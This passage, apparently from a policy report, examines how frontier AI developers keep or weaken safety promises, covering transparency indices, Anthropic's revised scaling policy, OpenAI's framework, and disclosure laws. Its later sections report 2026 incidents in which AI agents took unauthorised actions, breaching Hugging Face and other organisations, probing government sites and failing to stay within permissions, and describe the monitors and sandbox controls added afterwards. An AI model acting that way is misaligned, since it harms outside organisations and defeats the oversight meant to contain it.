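Comparing companies with one another avoids part of this problem, because they all faced the same new questions. Amazon lost 2 points between 2024 and 2025, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. A harder test alone does not easily explain such different losses. Mistral did not submit a report in 2025, which may account for some of its fall, but Meta did and still lost about half its score. Some companies also withheld information they had previously disclosed. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but withheld all three in 2025.

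The choice of questions also affects the rankings. OpenAI had the best score in the White House study but ranked fifth in this index among the six companies assessed in all three years. IBM scored 95 in this index and only 53% in the White House study. A company can therefore truthfully advertise whichever ranking is more favorable.

### Conduct or paperwork

Publishing scores seems to change what companies disclose. In 2024, the transparency researchers began asking companies to submit their own reports instead of relying on what was already public. Fourteen did so, and some set up internal processes to prepare the reports. On average, each company released new information on about 17 of the 100 indicators, which explains much of that year's rise in the average score from 37 to 58.

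The effect did not last at every company. In 2025 Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies, and only seven submitted reports. The researchers compiled reports themselves for six important companies that had not, including Anthropic and xAI. The remaining ten received no score. One had explained that its team was too busy, and another that it did not see itself as an AI developer. Refusing to take part therefore risks a low score mainly for prominent companies, since less prominent ones may not be scored at all.

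Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, five members of the Frontier Model Forum, finished in the middle of the 2025 ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. If that is right, reputation encourages a developer to be no worse than its rivals. It would do little about a practice they all neglect, such as independent review of safety tests, and it would not stop them from weakening their pledges together.

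The AI Safety Index offers similar evidence. Cumming announced in December 2025 that five companies had taken part in its survey "for the first time", although xAI at least had answered it before. Anthropic and Google DeepMind were praised for completing it and for describing their whistleblowing policies. In July 2026 Meta answered as well but xAI stopped, so the number of companies taking part stayed at five while the number assessed rose from eight to nine. Tegmark told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions", and that few companies had initially wanted to take part. He is not a disinterested source, but participation has risen since the first editions.

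xAI's withdrawal fits the doubt that Raemon raised about Saunders's principles, that the people who most need judging will not volunteer. The company had just received a failing grade for current harms, and it went on to receive a failing grade overall. It might have decided that further answers would only give its critics more to quote.

A candid answer can invite criticism. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its external testing of a model related to its internal use, and it admitted that the testing finished only after the model had been broadly used inside the company. The Future of Life Institute then advised OpenAI to assess the risks before such use. Developers that had disclosed nothing on the subject could not receive such specific criticism. Because the letter grades are averages, readers cannot tell whether those developers lost more for their silence than OpenAI did for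 its admission.

Meta is the index's main example of improvement. In December the institute advised it to complete the survey and disclose more, and by July it had completed the survey and published a more detailed safety framework. Its overall score rose by 0.22. It also moved from sixth place to fourth, but it would have done so even with its old score, because xAI and Z.ai both fell below that score.

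Meta's grades rose in the domains of risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance, where the evidence consists largely of tests, policies and procedures. Its grade fell from D+ to D− for current harms, the domain that tries to measure results. One reviewer cited its record on children's safety, which had led to a jury finding of $375 million against it. The institute had added its indicators on incidents and military use to this domain, so the lower grade may reflect stricter criteria as well as worse conduct. Overall, the grades do not show that Meta's models became safer.

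Meta may also have had reasons for the new framework that were unrelated to its score. Five developers, including Meta, published or updated their frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. Reviewers also noticed that Meta's attitude to advanced AI changed after a leadership reshuffle. To isolate the effect of scoring, researchers would need to compare scored companies with similar unscored ones, or at least find a change that came soon after a grade and had no other obvious cause. Such a comparison may never be possible because there are so few frontier developers.

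### Who reads the scores?

Few members of the public will ever study 37 indicators, so the readers are more likely to be journalists, campaigners, officials and the companies themselves. Kogen (2024), cited by Wang and colleagues, studied an older index that scores technology and telecommunications companies on users' rights. After reading the organisation's internal documents and interviewing representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, Kogen concluded that the index had given social movements clear, newsworthy information that they could use. A scorecard for AI could do the same for a few hundred people who already care about the issue.

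Business customers may be another attentive audience. The three most transparent companies in 2025, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. Wan and colleagues found that such companies were consistently more open than those that serve consumers or both groups. A bank can question an AI company before signing a contract, which someone downloading a free app usually can't do. This is only a correlation, though, and with so few companies it might reflect the priorities of these three firms.

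There is little sign that consumers or investors as a whole have punished secrecy. When Wan and colleagues reported the fall in transparency, they also described OpenAI as the world's most valuable private company and Anthropic as one of the fastest-growing technology companies in history. AI products had gained 1.2 billion consumer users in three years. These figures do not show that people approve of how the companies behave, since someone may dislike a developer's secrecy and still use its product because it is good and the alternatives are no more open. But a developer looking at these figures would not conclude that withholding information about its training data was doing it much harm.

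### What people want, and what they do

It is easier to find evidence of public opinion about AI than of public behaviour. Cumming reported that more than 120,000 people, including the chief executive of Z.ai, had signed the statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until it is controllable and has public support. The institute has also promoted the statement by claiming in a headline that a poll shows Americans do not want superintelligence.

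Signatures show that many people care enough to add their names, but signatories choose themselves, so they cannot represent the whole public. A poll of a representative sample can, if its questions are fair, but an organisation campaigning for a ban has an interest in how they are worded. Even a perfect poll on superintelligence would reveal little about accountability, because it would not show whether people could name the companies trying to build it or knew that four leading developers had weakened their pledges to pause. People who oppose superintelligence also might not support a particular law against it, for example because they distrust the government that would enforce it.

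Polls are better suited to measuring the consent that Saunders's first principle requires, since they can record before anyone takes a risk whether people would accept it. But poll answers have no consequences for a developer unless a legislator, customer or employee acts on them.

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in early 2026 is more informative because it had financial consequences. The Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model. Anthropic refused because of its concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and according to the Future of Life Institute it forfeited the contract. Its limits were simple enough for a very large audience to understand, as Habryka's argument requires. Because the company kept them when doing so was expensive, the refusal is stronger evidence about the company than promises kept at no cost.

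The penalty, however, came from a customer that wanted fewer limits. To find out whether the public made up for it, researchers would have to look at subscriptions, investment and recruitment, none of which the AI Safety Index measures. A rise in any of them after the dispute would not be enough evidence, because Anthropic was also releasing new models and growing quickly. They would also have to compare Anthropic with its rivals over the same weeks, check whether new users remained months later, and ask people why they had switched. Sales figures alone would not show whether a customer admired the refusal, first saw the company in the news or preferred its latest model.

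The refusal did not settle Anthropic's reputation among close followers of the subject either. The index's reviewers credited the company's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, but criticised its "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to an American strike on a school in Iran. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, maintained that the military's use of the system did not violate those limits, because a human had made the final decision. An outsider would need to know what the model contributed to the strike to judge that defence, and Amodei said that even he did not know how the military had used it.

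## Case reports of promises under competitive pressure, 2023 to 2026

A scorecard records what a company had published by a certain date, but rarely how the company acts when a close rival or an upcoming model release makes a promise harder to keep. Learning that requires following particular promises over time and asking what the company promised, what put pressure on it, who found out and how, and what happened next.

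### OpenAI's promise about "Critical" systems

OpenAI's promise not to release its most dangerous models came out of an argument among its staff. The draft Preparedness Framework gave examples of "Critical" systems, such as one that could create a new biological threat capable of killing millions of people, or one that could do AI research by itself and start a runaway cycle of self-improvement. A senior executive asked, in effect, whether there might be situations where one would want to deploy such a system. Saunders took this to mean that OpenAI might knowingly release something dangerous if it thought that was the right thing to do. He says the question started his thinking about the principles.

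The employees who objected won, and Saunders gives the company some credit for that. No outsider took part, so the case offers evidence of what colleagues can achieve but little evidence of what the public can. The promise also required little of OpenAI when the company made it, because it concerned systems that had not yet been built.

By August 2024, many and possibly all of the people who had spoken up in that discussion had left OpenAI. The head of the Superalignment team had resigned, and the company had removed the head of the Preparedness team from the team in circumstances Saunders found unclear. A promise that no law enforces depends heavily on employees who will object when the company is about to break it, and OpenAI now had fewer of them. A scorecard would have recorded no decline, because the wording of the promise had not changed. Outsiders know about the argument mainly because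 one participant resigned and wrote about it.

### The board and the exit agreements

OpenAI had also promised that a nonprofit board would put the company's mission ahead of profit. When the board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered jobs to him and employees who wanted to follow him. The company could have lost nearly all its staff, and Altman soon returned.

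Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, wrote in *The Economist* in May 2024 that self-governance could not reliably withstand profit incentives and that governments should regulate AI companies. They had some reason to blame OpenAI's structure more than their own handling of the dispute, which they had lost. Saunders, who was not on the board, blamed both sides and stopped believing that OpenAI's leaders were acting in good faith.

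Also in May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox on OpenAI's exit agreements, under which departing employees could lose their equity if they criticised the company. OpenAI had kept the agreements secret from current employees, so nobody could consider them when deciding whether to join or raise a concern. According to Saunders, the company refused to negotiate over the terms, and deflected and minimised when the story began to come out. Within about a week of Piper's report, OpenAI had begun to release former employees from the terms.

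This is probably the best example of exposure changing a frontier developer's behavior, but the circumstances were unusually favorable. Documents established the facts, and readers needed no technical knowledge to see what was wrong with threatening people's savings to keep them quiet about a dangerous technology. The people who cared most were OpenAI's own researchers, whom rivals would gladly have hired. Giving up the agreements also did not delay any models. Few of these conditions would hold in a dispute over whether OpenAI had tested a model for long enough.

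The agreements also led Saunders to speak out, the opposite of their intended effect. He had planned to leave mostly quietly, to avoid making trouble for colleagues who still thought it worth staying. He says the agreements broke his trust completely, and within months he gave evidence to the Senate.

The episode also made one kind of promise easy to specify. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its safety framework, commits the company not to use non-disparagement terms in ways that could discourage employees from publicly raising safety concerns. If an agreement contains such a clause, employees may disclose that it exists. Whether or not OpenAI's embarrassment prompted these commitments, they rule out the two features that made OpenAI's agreements so effective.

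### A clause about rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI added an exception for competition to its Preparedness Framework. Savine explains in *Anthropic's Last Brake Disconnects* that OpenAI could lower its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had actually changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, satisfy itself that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

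OpenAI announced this change itself, unlike the exit agreements, which it had reason to conceal. The clause is also easier to defend than it may look. Promising to cooperate only while others do is a familiar strategy in repeated games, and it may encourage rivals to cooperate too. An unconditional promise gives them less encouragement if everyone expects the company to abandon it under pressure.

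Conditional cooperation requires each side to see what the other is doing. A developer usually cannot examine a rival's safeguards, and it has a motive to underestimate them. The condition that OpenAI stay more protective than its rival also sets no fixed minimum. Suppose, on an invented scale from 0 to 1, that OpenAI has safeguards worth 0.9 and a rival releases a comparable system with safeguards worth 0.5. OpenAI could drop to 0.6 and still be more protective. If the rival then fell to 0.3, OpenAI could fall to 0.4. The other condition, about overall risk, might prevent this, but OpenAI would also decide whether that condition was met.

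The public acknowledgement is the only one of the four conditions that an outsider could easily check. It is still worth having, because journalists and legislators could then ask OpenAI which rival it had in mind and what evidence it had.

Savine, a critic of these changes, argues that in February 2025 Google DeepMind had already made any pause of its own depend on the rest of the industry. By early 2026, Anthropic, the developer that had done most to popularise the pause pledge, had adopted the same reasoning.

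### Anthropic's old pledge

Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It divided safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more capable models. Under the policy, Anthropic would pause if a model was about to reach a capability for which the company lacked the safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, still described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

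Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) contained an exception from the start, which Williams and Freund trace through successive versions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, from October 2024, was much broader, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would also make the case for regulation to the US government. The exception was in a footnote, and many people continued to believe that the pledge was binding. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic failed to correct them.

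If Anthropic's own account is right, the pledge did affect what the company did. In announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with leading it to build better classifiers, filters that block requests and answers that might help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. The company activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 and found the cost reasonable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have now done so. Competition for a good reputation seems to have helped for a while.

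Anthropic loosened some requirements when it had to meet them. In its record of policy revisions, Anthropic (2026) admits to several lapses in the policy's first year. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged the resulting risk minimal and responded partly by extending the interval between tests from three months to six, which it said would prevent rushed work. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it also narrowed that level's security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. The company argued that the danger at this level came much more from large numbers of outside users than from a few employees.

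Anthropic disclosed every change, and each had a plausible reason. But to judge the changes, outsiders would have needed to know whether three-month testing lowered the quality of the work and how likely an employee was to steal a model, and only Anthropic had good evidence on either question.

Under Anthropic's old policy, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, Anthropic had to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that threshold. It added that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and depended on judgements more subjective than it would have liked. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway. Fourteen days later, it replaced the policy and dropped the threshold.

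### What Anthropic promises now

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company's own commitments include keeping at least its existing ASL-3 protections. Stronger measures, such as security good enough to resist theft by foreign governments, moved to the industry recommendations, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

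A pledge to delay survives in an appendix, but only for "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. It applies in two situations. One is that Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The other is that it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Put together, the two give this result:

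| | Every relevant rival has strong safeguards | At least one rival does not |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Delay if necessary | Delay if necessary |
| The race is close | Delay if necessary to match the rivals | No promise to delay |

People worry most about the situation in the bottom right-hand corner, where Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts the deepest cuts in safety and the gain from breaking a promise is likely to be greatest. In the other three situations, waiting puts Anthropic at relatively little disadvantage, because it is ahead or because its rivals are careful too. This makes the new promise easier to keep, so outsiders will learn less about the company from seeing it kept.

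This commitment is also harder to check. Anthropic warns that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in and will have to use its judgement. If it is in the lead, it will delay only until it no longer believes the lead is significant. Journalists could have noticed if Anthropic broke a promise to pause, but they could hardly show that it had misjudged how close a competitor's unreleased model was to its own.

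Anthropic also committed to making a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it is clearly better and Anthropic could copy it at similar or lower cost, but it won't necessarily delay anything in the meantime. In April 2026 the company clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, which it had always been, as is every other developer.

### Why the company gave up the pledge

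Anthropic's main argument is the collective action problem that Askell and colleagues described. If one developer stops while others carry on with weak protections, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do useful safety research. In Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said Anthropic had hoped the original pledges might lead to a treaty or legislation, which had not materialised. He said the company would have no real credibility to talk about risks if it simply stopped training while others went ahead. He also told *TIME*, as quoted by Semafor, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

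Anthropic also found that its thresholds did not produce the clear warnings it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, and the results remained ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished. A company in this position has enough evidence of risk to doubt that it can safely continue, but not enough to persuade governments to restrain all developers.

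Some of the highest requirements may have been impossible to meet. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which judged that security against the most capable state attackers was not currently possible and would probably need help from the national security community.

In explaining the change, Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of the new policy, argued that the old pledge encouraged dishonesty. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could force Anthropic to adopt very burdensome safeguards or stop work, so the people assessing the model were under pressure to find that it had not. He also compared the old goals to trying to run five kilometres at world-record pace, which would produce a slower time than aiming for a personal best.

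This deserves serious attention because it is the same problem with self-assessment that the Gujarat auditors had, but within a single company. The obvious remedy in Gujarat was to take the assessment away from people who gained from a lenient answer. Anthropic instead removed the penalty for a strict one. This may well make its reports more candid, but it does so by making an alarming finding much less consequential.

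The history fits the rule that a company keeps a promise as long as it expects breaking it to hurt its reputation more than it would help the company. Anthropic met the ASL-3 requirements, which it found a reasonable burden, and withdrew from the later ones, which might have made it lose its place at the frontier. A company that sincerely cared about safety and believed its own argument about careless rivals would have done the same, so the pattern does not reveal Anthropic's motives.

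### The critics, and how much it mattered

Shakeel Hashim, writing in Transformer, accepted that the argument made sense on its own terms but still found the change disquieting. The original policy had expressed the principle that a developer should not build what it could not confidently make safe. He thought Anthropic was playing a word game by repeatedly saying it "cannot" commit to certain measures alone, and that "will not" would have been more accurate. He hoped the failure of voluntary pauses would at least strengthen the case for rules that companies could not discard.

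In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz asked how far Anthropic had broken its promises and noted that Karnofsky had not worked there when the company made them. This is a general weakness of corporate promises, because the person who revises one may not feel personally bound by it and may sincerely think it was a mistake from the start.

Williams and Freund were rather negative about the policy at first but became more positive as they studied it. They thought Anthropic had three choices. It could keep the pledge and pause, keep it and use the exception, or drop it and explain why. The second would have tempted the company to argue that it was adding little to the world's risk even when it was adding a lot. They preferred the third to a promise Anthropic would not have kept. They were less troubled than others by the loss of the pledge, partly because they had never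 thought the company was likely to pause.

If they were right about that, the pledge had been giving the public false reassurance, and withdrawing it was more honest. Yet they also thought the pledge had put more of Anthropic's reputation at stake. Under it, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators, whereas a report that admits the risk is too high and justifies the release anyway will draw less attention. Anthropic also had options between keeping the pledge and dropping it. Williams and Freund suggest minimum staffing for safety goals, or a requirement that the board approve the release of models above a certain capability. Anthropic could also have let an outsider decide whether a rival's behaviour justified using the exception.

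Anthropic has replaced the pledge with more disclosure. It will publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. It promises to say when a model is dangerous in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are worse. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on comparison with rivals, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must approve the report. Other reports need approval only from the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy. Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it says are not hard commitments. By April 2026 it had met two of them. One was to launch ambitious research projects on security, which is much easier than succeeding in them, and Anthropic has since set more detailed goals for the projects themselves.

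Williams and Freund found the reports and the roadmap valuable, but noted that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. In Bovens and his colleagues' terms, the change gives an audience more information but reduces the consequences that may follow.

The public had little chance to react to the new policy. It took effect on 24 February, in the week of Anthropic's confrontation with the Pentagon, when most of the attention was on whether the company would give up its limits on military use. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* put the contract at stake at $200 million and cited a source who denied any connection between the two events. People noticed the simple promise that Anthropic kept that week, at considerable cost, more than the complicated one it withdrew.

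Voters were not content to leave the matter to companies. In the same week, Transformer reported a poll of 6,799 likely voters in closely contested districts and states. Given only those two options, 62% of voters in the House districts preferred a ban on AI development to no regulation, and 20% preferred no regulation. Most preferred guardrails to either. An advocacy group commissioned the poll, so the exact figures need some caution. Even if they are accurate, the poll gave these voters no way to affect what Anthropic put in its policy.

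Williams and Freund feared that other developers could follow Anthropic in weakening their promises without publishing anything extra in return. It is hard to say whether any have, since OpenAI and perhaps Google had weakened theirs first. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* described Anthropic's change as part of a trend that grew with the companies' profit incentives, and found that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had a robust commitment against releasing systems they judged highly dangerous. Chris Painter of METR, who had read an early draft, gave *TIME* a different explanation, which appears in Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026). He thought Anthropic was moving into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models.

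### Who disclosed the incidents of 2026

In 2026 several developers had incidents to disclose in which their AI agents had taken unauthorised actions against outside organisations, a more serious matter than a changed policy. AI agents are systems that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had promised the White House in 2023 to share information about risks with governments and with one another. How the incidents became public is a small test of that promise.

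The best-known case involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. It disclosed a breach on 16 July, three days after the attack ended. OpenAI concluded only on 20 July, four days later, that its own agents had probably been responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI could not have disclosed its role before then, and the more worrying failure was that it did not know its agents were involved. OpenAI and two independent organisations later published accounts of the incident.

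Anthropic published its own cases on 30 July, two weeks after Hugging Face's announcement. Its models had breached three organisations during tests, with the earliest incident in April, more than three months before. Anthropic might have disclosed the breaches anyway, or it might have done so because it expected people to start looking for them.

Google confirmed a case of its own after a newspaper reported it. The Australian government learned of a June intrusion in September, a long wait for information that might help it protect itself.

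These delays suggest that disclosure is more likely when an outside organization has its own evidence and is free to speak. Hugging Face had its own records and technical staff, and it did not need OpenAI's permission to speak. In that respect it resembled the engineering colleges that checked Gujarat's auditors. When a dangerous test result stays inside a developer's computers, there is no such outside witness, so the public will usually hear of it only from the company, an employee or a reporter whom an employee trusts. The delays are not a fair ranking of the companies' honesty, because the incidents differed and a company may need weeks to establish what happened.

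### The pauses

Semafor noted that in February the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. By the end of August, OpenAI and Anthropic had each slowed some of their work without any regulator requiring it.

OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) contrasts Anthropic's pauses with its earlier position that advancing capabilities created no immediate need to pause as long as it followed its safeguards. Anthropic said the pauses affected some training environments and gave it time to install live monitoring and strengthen the isolated systems where it runs tests.

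Both companies also added controls (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's new tools should alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of worrying activity by a model, and pause the model automatically if the teams can't resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic built a system to block apparent attempts to escape or exploit a test, and cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. Outside experts welcomed the measures, though some thought more was needed. Saunders's ranking of evidence suggests one reason, since a monitor can limit the damage from a misbehaving agent without explaining the behaviour. Where the risk is catastrophic, he considered it unacceptably dangerous to stop a particular harmful behaviour without understanding why it arose, because nobody would know how many similar problems remained.

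Public scrutiny probably contributed to OpenAI's August pause, which came after the victim of a breach made it public. But the incident also revealed a practical fault that OpenAI had its own reasons to fix, and intruding into another company's systems creates legal risk regardless of press coverage. Anthropic began moving about 150 product engineers to security work in April, months before it disclosed any incident, so public criticism of the incidents can't have prompted the move, although fear of future criticism might have.

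OpenAI announced a much broader pause in late September, covering other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. The news agencies disagreed about the cause. The Press Trust of India (2026) traced it to an agent's conduct in a training run on 20 September, which would make it a response to internal monitoring. The Associated Press (2026) connected it to incidents that OpenAI had disclosed only hours earlier, in which agents had probed US government sites over the summer. On that account, political and legal exposure look more important. Both accounts may be right, since OpenAI would have had more to lose from the agent's conduct in training once it had disclosed the summer incidents.

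OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it, most likely because of internal tests. The model did not reliably stay within its permissions, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Outsiders could not have demanded this decision because they did not have the test results. A safety framework should produce this kind of restraint, which came at a real commercial cost. But the public learned of the decision from a newspaper's report, and a company that had tested the model less thoroughly would have had no bad result to act on.

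Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a more general slowdown in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and Altman said OpenAI would match it. The other two depend on competitors and governments, and companies that agree to slow down together may face antitrust suits. As in the February policy, though in a more hopeful form, Anthropic's position was that it would accept a slower race if the others did.

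Employees made a similar appeal in a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. A letter has no force by itself, but developers need the employees who sign it. Saunders drew the same lesson from Szilárd, who petitioned only after he had done the work he could have withheld. Researchers who still work at a frontier developer can still withhold theirs.

These pauses were narrower than the exit strategy Saunders had in mind. He suggested that a developer could stop making its models more capable and concentrate on making them reliable, under conditions it had written down in advance. OpenAI and Anthropic improvised their pauses after something had gone wrong. OpenAI has said that it will resume the work it stopped in September when it is confident that it has additional safeguards. As of early October 2026, it was still up to OpenAI to decide when it had met that condition.

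### The cases that nobody hears about

Cases like these can help identify mechanisms, such as that a victim with its own evidence may speak before the developer does, or that an employee may talk because of the agreement meant to silence him. They are poor evidence of how often such things happen, because they include no promises that were broken in secret and few that were kept quietly.

The distortion can reverse a comparison between companies. Suppose one developer has four serious incidents in a year and publishes all of them, while another has ten, of which outsiders discover three. The public record would then show more incidents at the first developer, and anyone who judged by it would trust the wrong company. Anthropic's page of revisions, which lists tests that were three days late, creates the same problem on a smaller scale. Readers can hold those lapses against Anthropic, but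 they can't tell whether a developer that lists none had fewer or didn't write them down.

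## What disclosure laws and penalties add

Without a disclosure law, a developer that conceals a dangerous incident may only be breaking a voluntary promise. A law can make the concealment an offence and set a penalty for it. It can also fix a standard that the company cannot rewrite when it becomes inconvenient, protect employees who report a breach, and put the same burden on every competitor. The first laws on frontier AI do some of these things much better than others.

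### SB 1047 and Principle 1

SB 1047, the California bill that Saunders defended in 2024, would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million to train. He thought two of its provisions mattered most. Developers would have had to give outsiders information about their risk assessments and safety measures, and employees could have safely reported a danger of critical harm, even if nothing had gone wrong yet and the company had broken no existing law. Companies would still have made their own decisions about risk, but outsiders would have known what they decided, and the government could have intervened if a decision was clearly unreasonable.

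Saunders accused Anthropic of violating Principle 1, under which a developer should seek broad and legitimate authority, by persuading legislators to drop a proposed advisory office, the Frontier Model Division. He objected that someone known for urging governments to build AI expertise led Anthropic's policy team, yet the company discouraged a government that was trying to do so. If Anthropic feared misguided enforcement, he wrote, it could have asked for lower fines in cases where no harm had occurred, so that a bad decision by the state would be merely an annoyance.

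The charge is fair up to a point. Principle 1 doesn't oblige a company to support every new agency, and a vague mandate is a defect in a body meant to judge technical risks. But the principle is about letting people with no financial stake follow high-risk decisions, and removing the office left fewer such people able to do so. Saunders gave Anthropic some credit for reassessing the amended bill and concluding that it "presents a feasible compliance burden". He thought OpenAI behaved much worse. It opposed the bill and said the matter belonged to the federal government, though no similar federal law was under way. It could instead have proposed that the California law expire once a federal one existed.

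Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of what people used them for.

### Two state laws and a European one

A year later Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act follows it closely and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act sets separate rules for general-purpose models, with stricter duties for the most capable, which it presumes to carry "systemic risk".

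| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations for the stricter duties |
| Revenue threshold | $500 million a year for the main duties | $500 million a year | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
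| Enforcer | State Attorney General | State Attorney General | European Commission |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. If it materially changes the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. Before releasing a new model, it must report its assessment of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models it uses only internally. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether the company is following its framework.

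The company still writes most of the standard. SB 53 lists subjects a framework must cover, such as how the developer secures its model weights, but it sets no level of risk above which a company must stop. A developer could lawfully replace a pledge to pause with a weaker one, as Anthropic did in February 2026, as long as it published and explained the change. In terms of the earlier inequality, the law makes the public more likely to detect a broken promise but doesn't require the company to promise much.

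The European rules specify more of what a developer must do. Regardless of its own policy, the provider of a model with systemic risk must test the model, including by simulated attack, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, although providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations, order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines. No American state has comparable powers over a frontier model.

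### Which incidents a developer must report

The value of compulsory reporting depends on how the law defines an incident. Under SB 53, loss of control over a model or theft of its weights counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get round its controls also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

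These conditions would exclude many incidents like those of 2026. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, nobody was physically hurt, and the agents were taking part in an evaluation. A company that wanted to stay silent could have disputed whether the last definition applied. Even when a developer reports an incident, the public may learn little, because California exempts the reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymised yearly summaries.

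The Hugging Face breach became public the same week that members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act. Erin Houchin, one of the bill's Republican sponsors, said in a release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office that such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". At least in summary, the bill has a broader definition, which lists loss of control without requiring an injury, and would make the largest developers report catastrophic risks that arise from internal use.

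Congress can also use subpoenas to get information without passing a law. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November 2026, and from January they will control the committees that can issue subpoenas. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents among the subjects that Democrats and outside groups want to investigate. A subpoena can reach documents that no reporting rule covers. But a committee must already suspect something to seek them, and interest in investigating may not last beyond the Democratic majorities.

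### Employees who report a danger

When an incident leaves no outside victim, an employee may be the only person able to reveal it. SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, and from using contracts to prevent such reports. OpenAI's old exit agreements are an obvious example of the contracts legislators had in mind. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports and update the employee on the status of each one.

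SB 53's whistleblower protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who notices a skipped test while working on something else may fall outside it. It protects reports to managers and public authorities, but does not give employees a general right to go to the press. It would not clearly have protected disclosures to Kelsey Piper for her report on the exit agreements.

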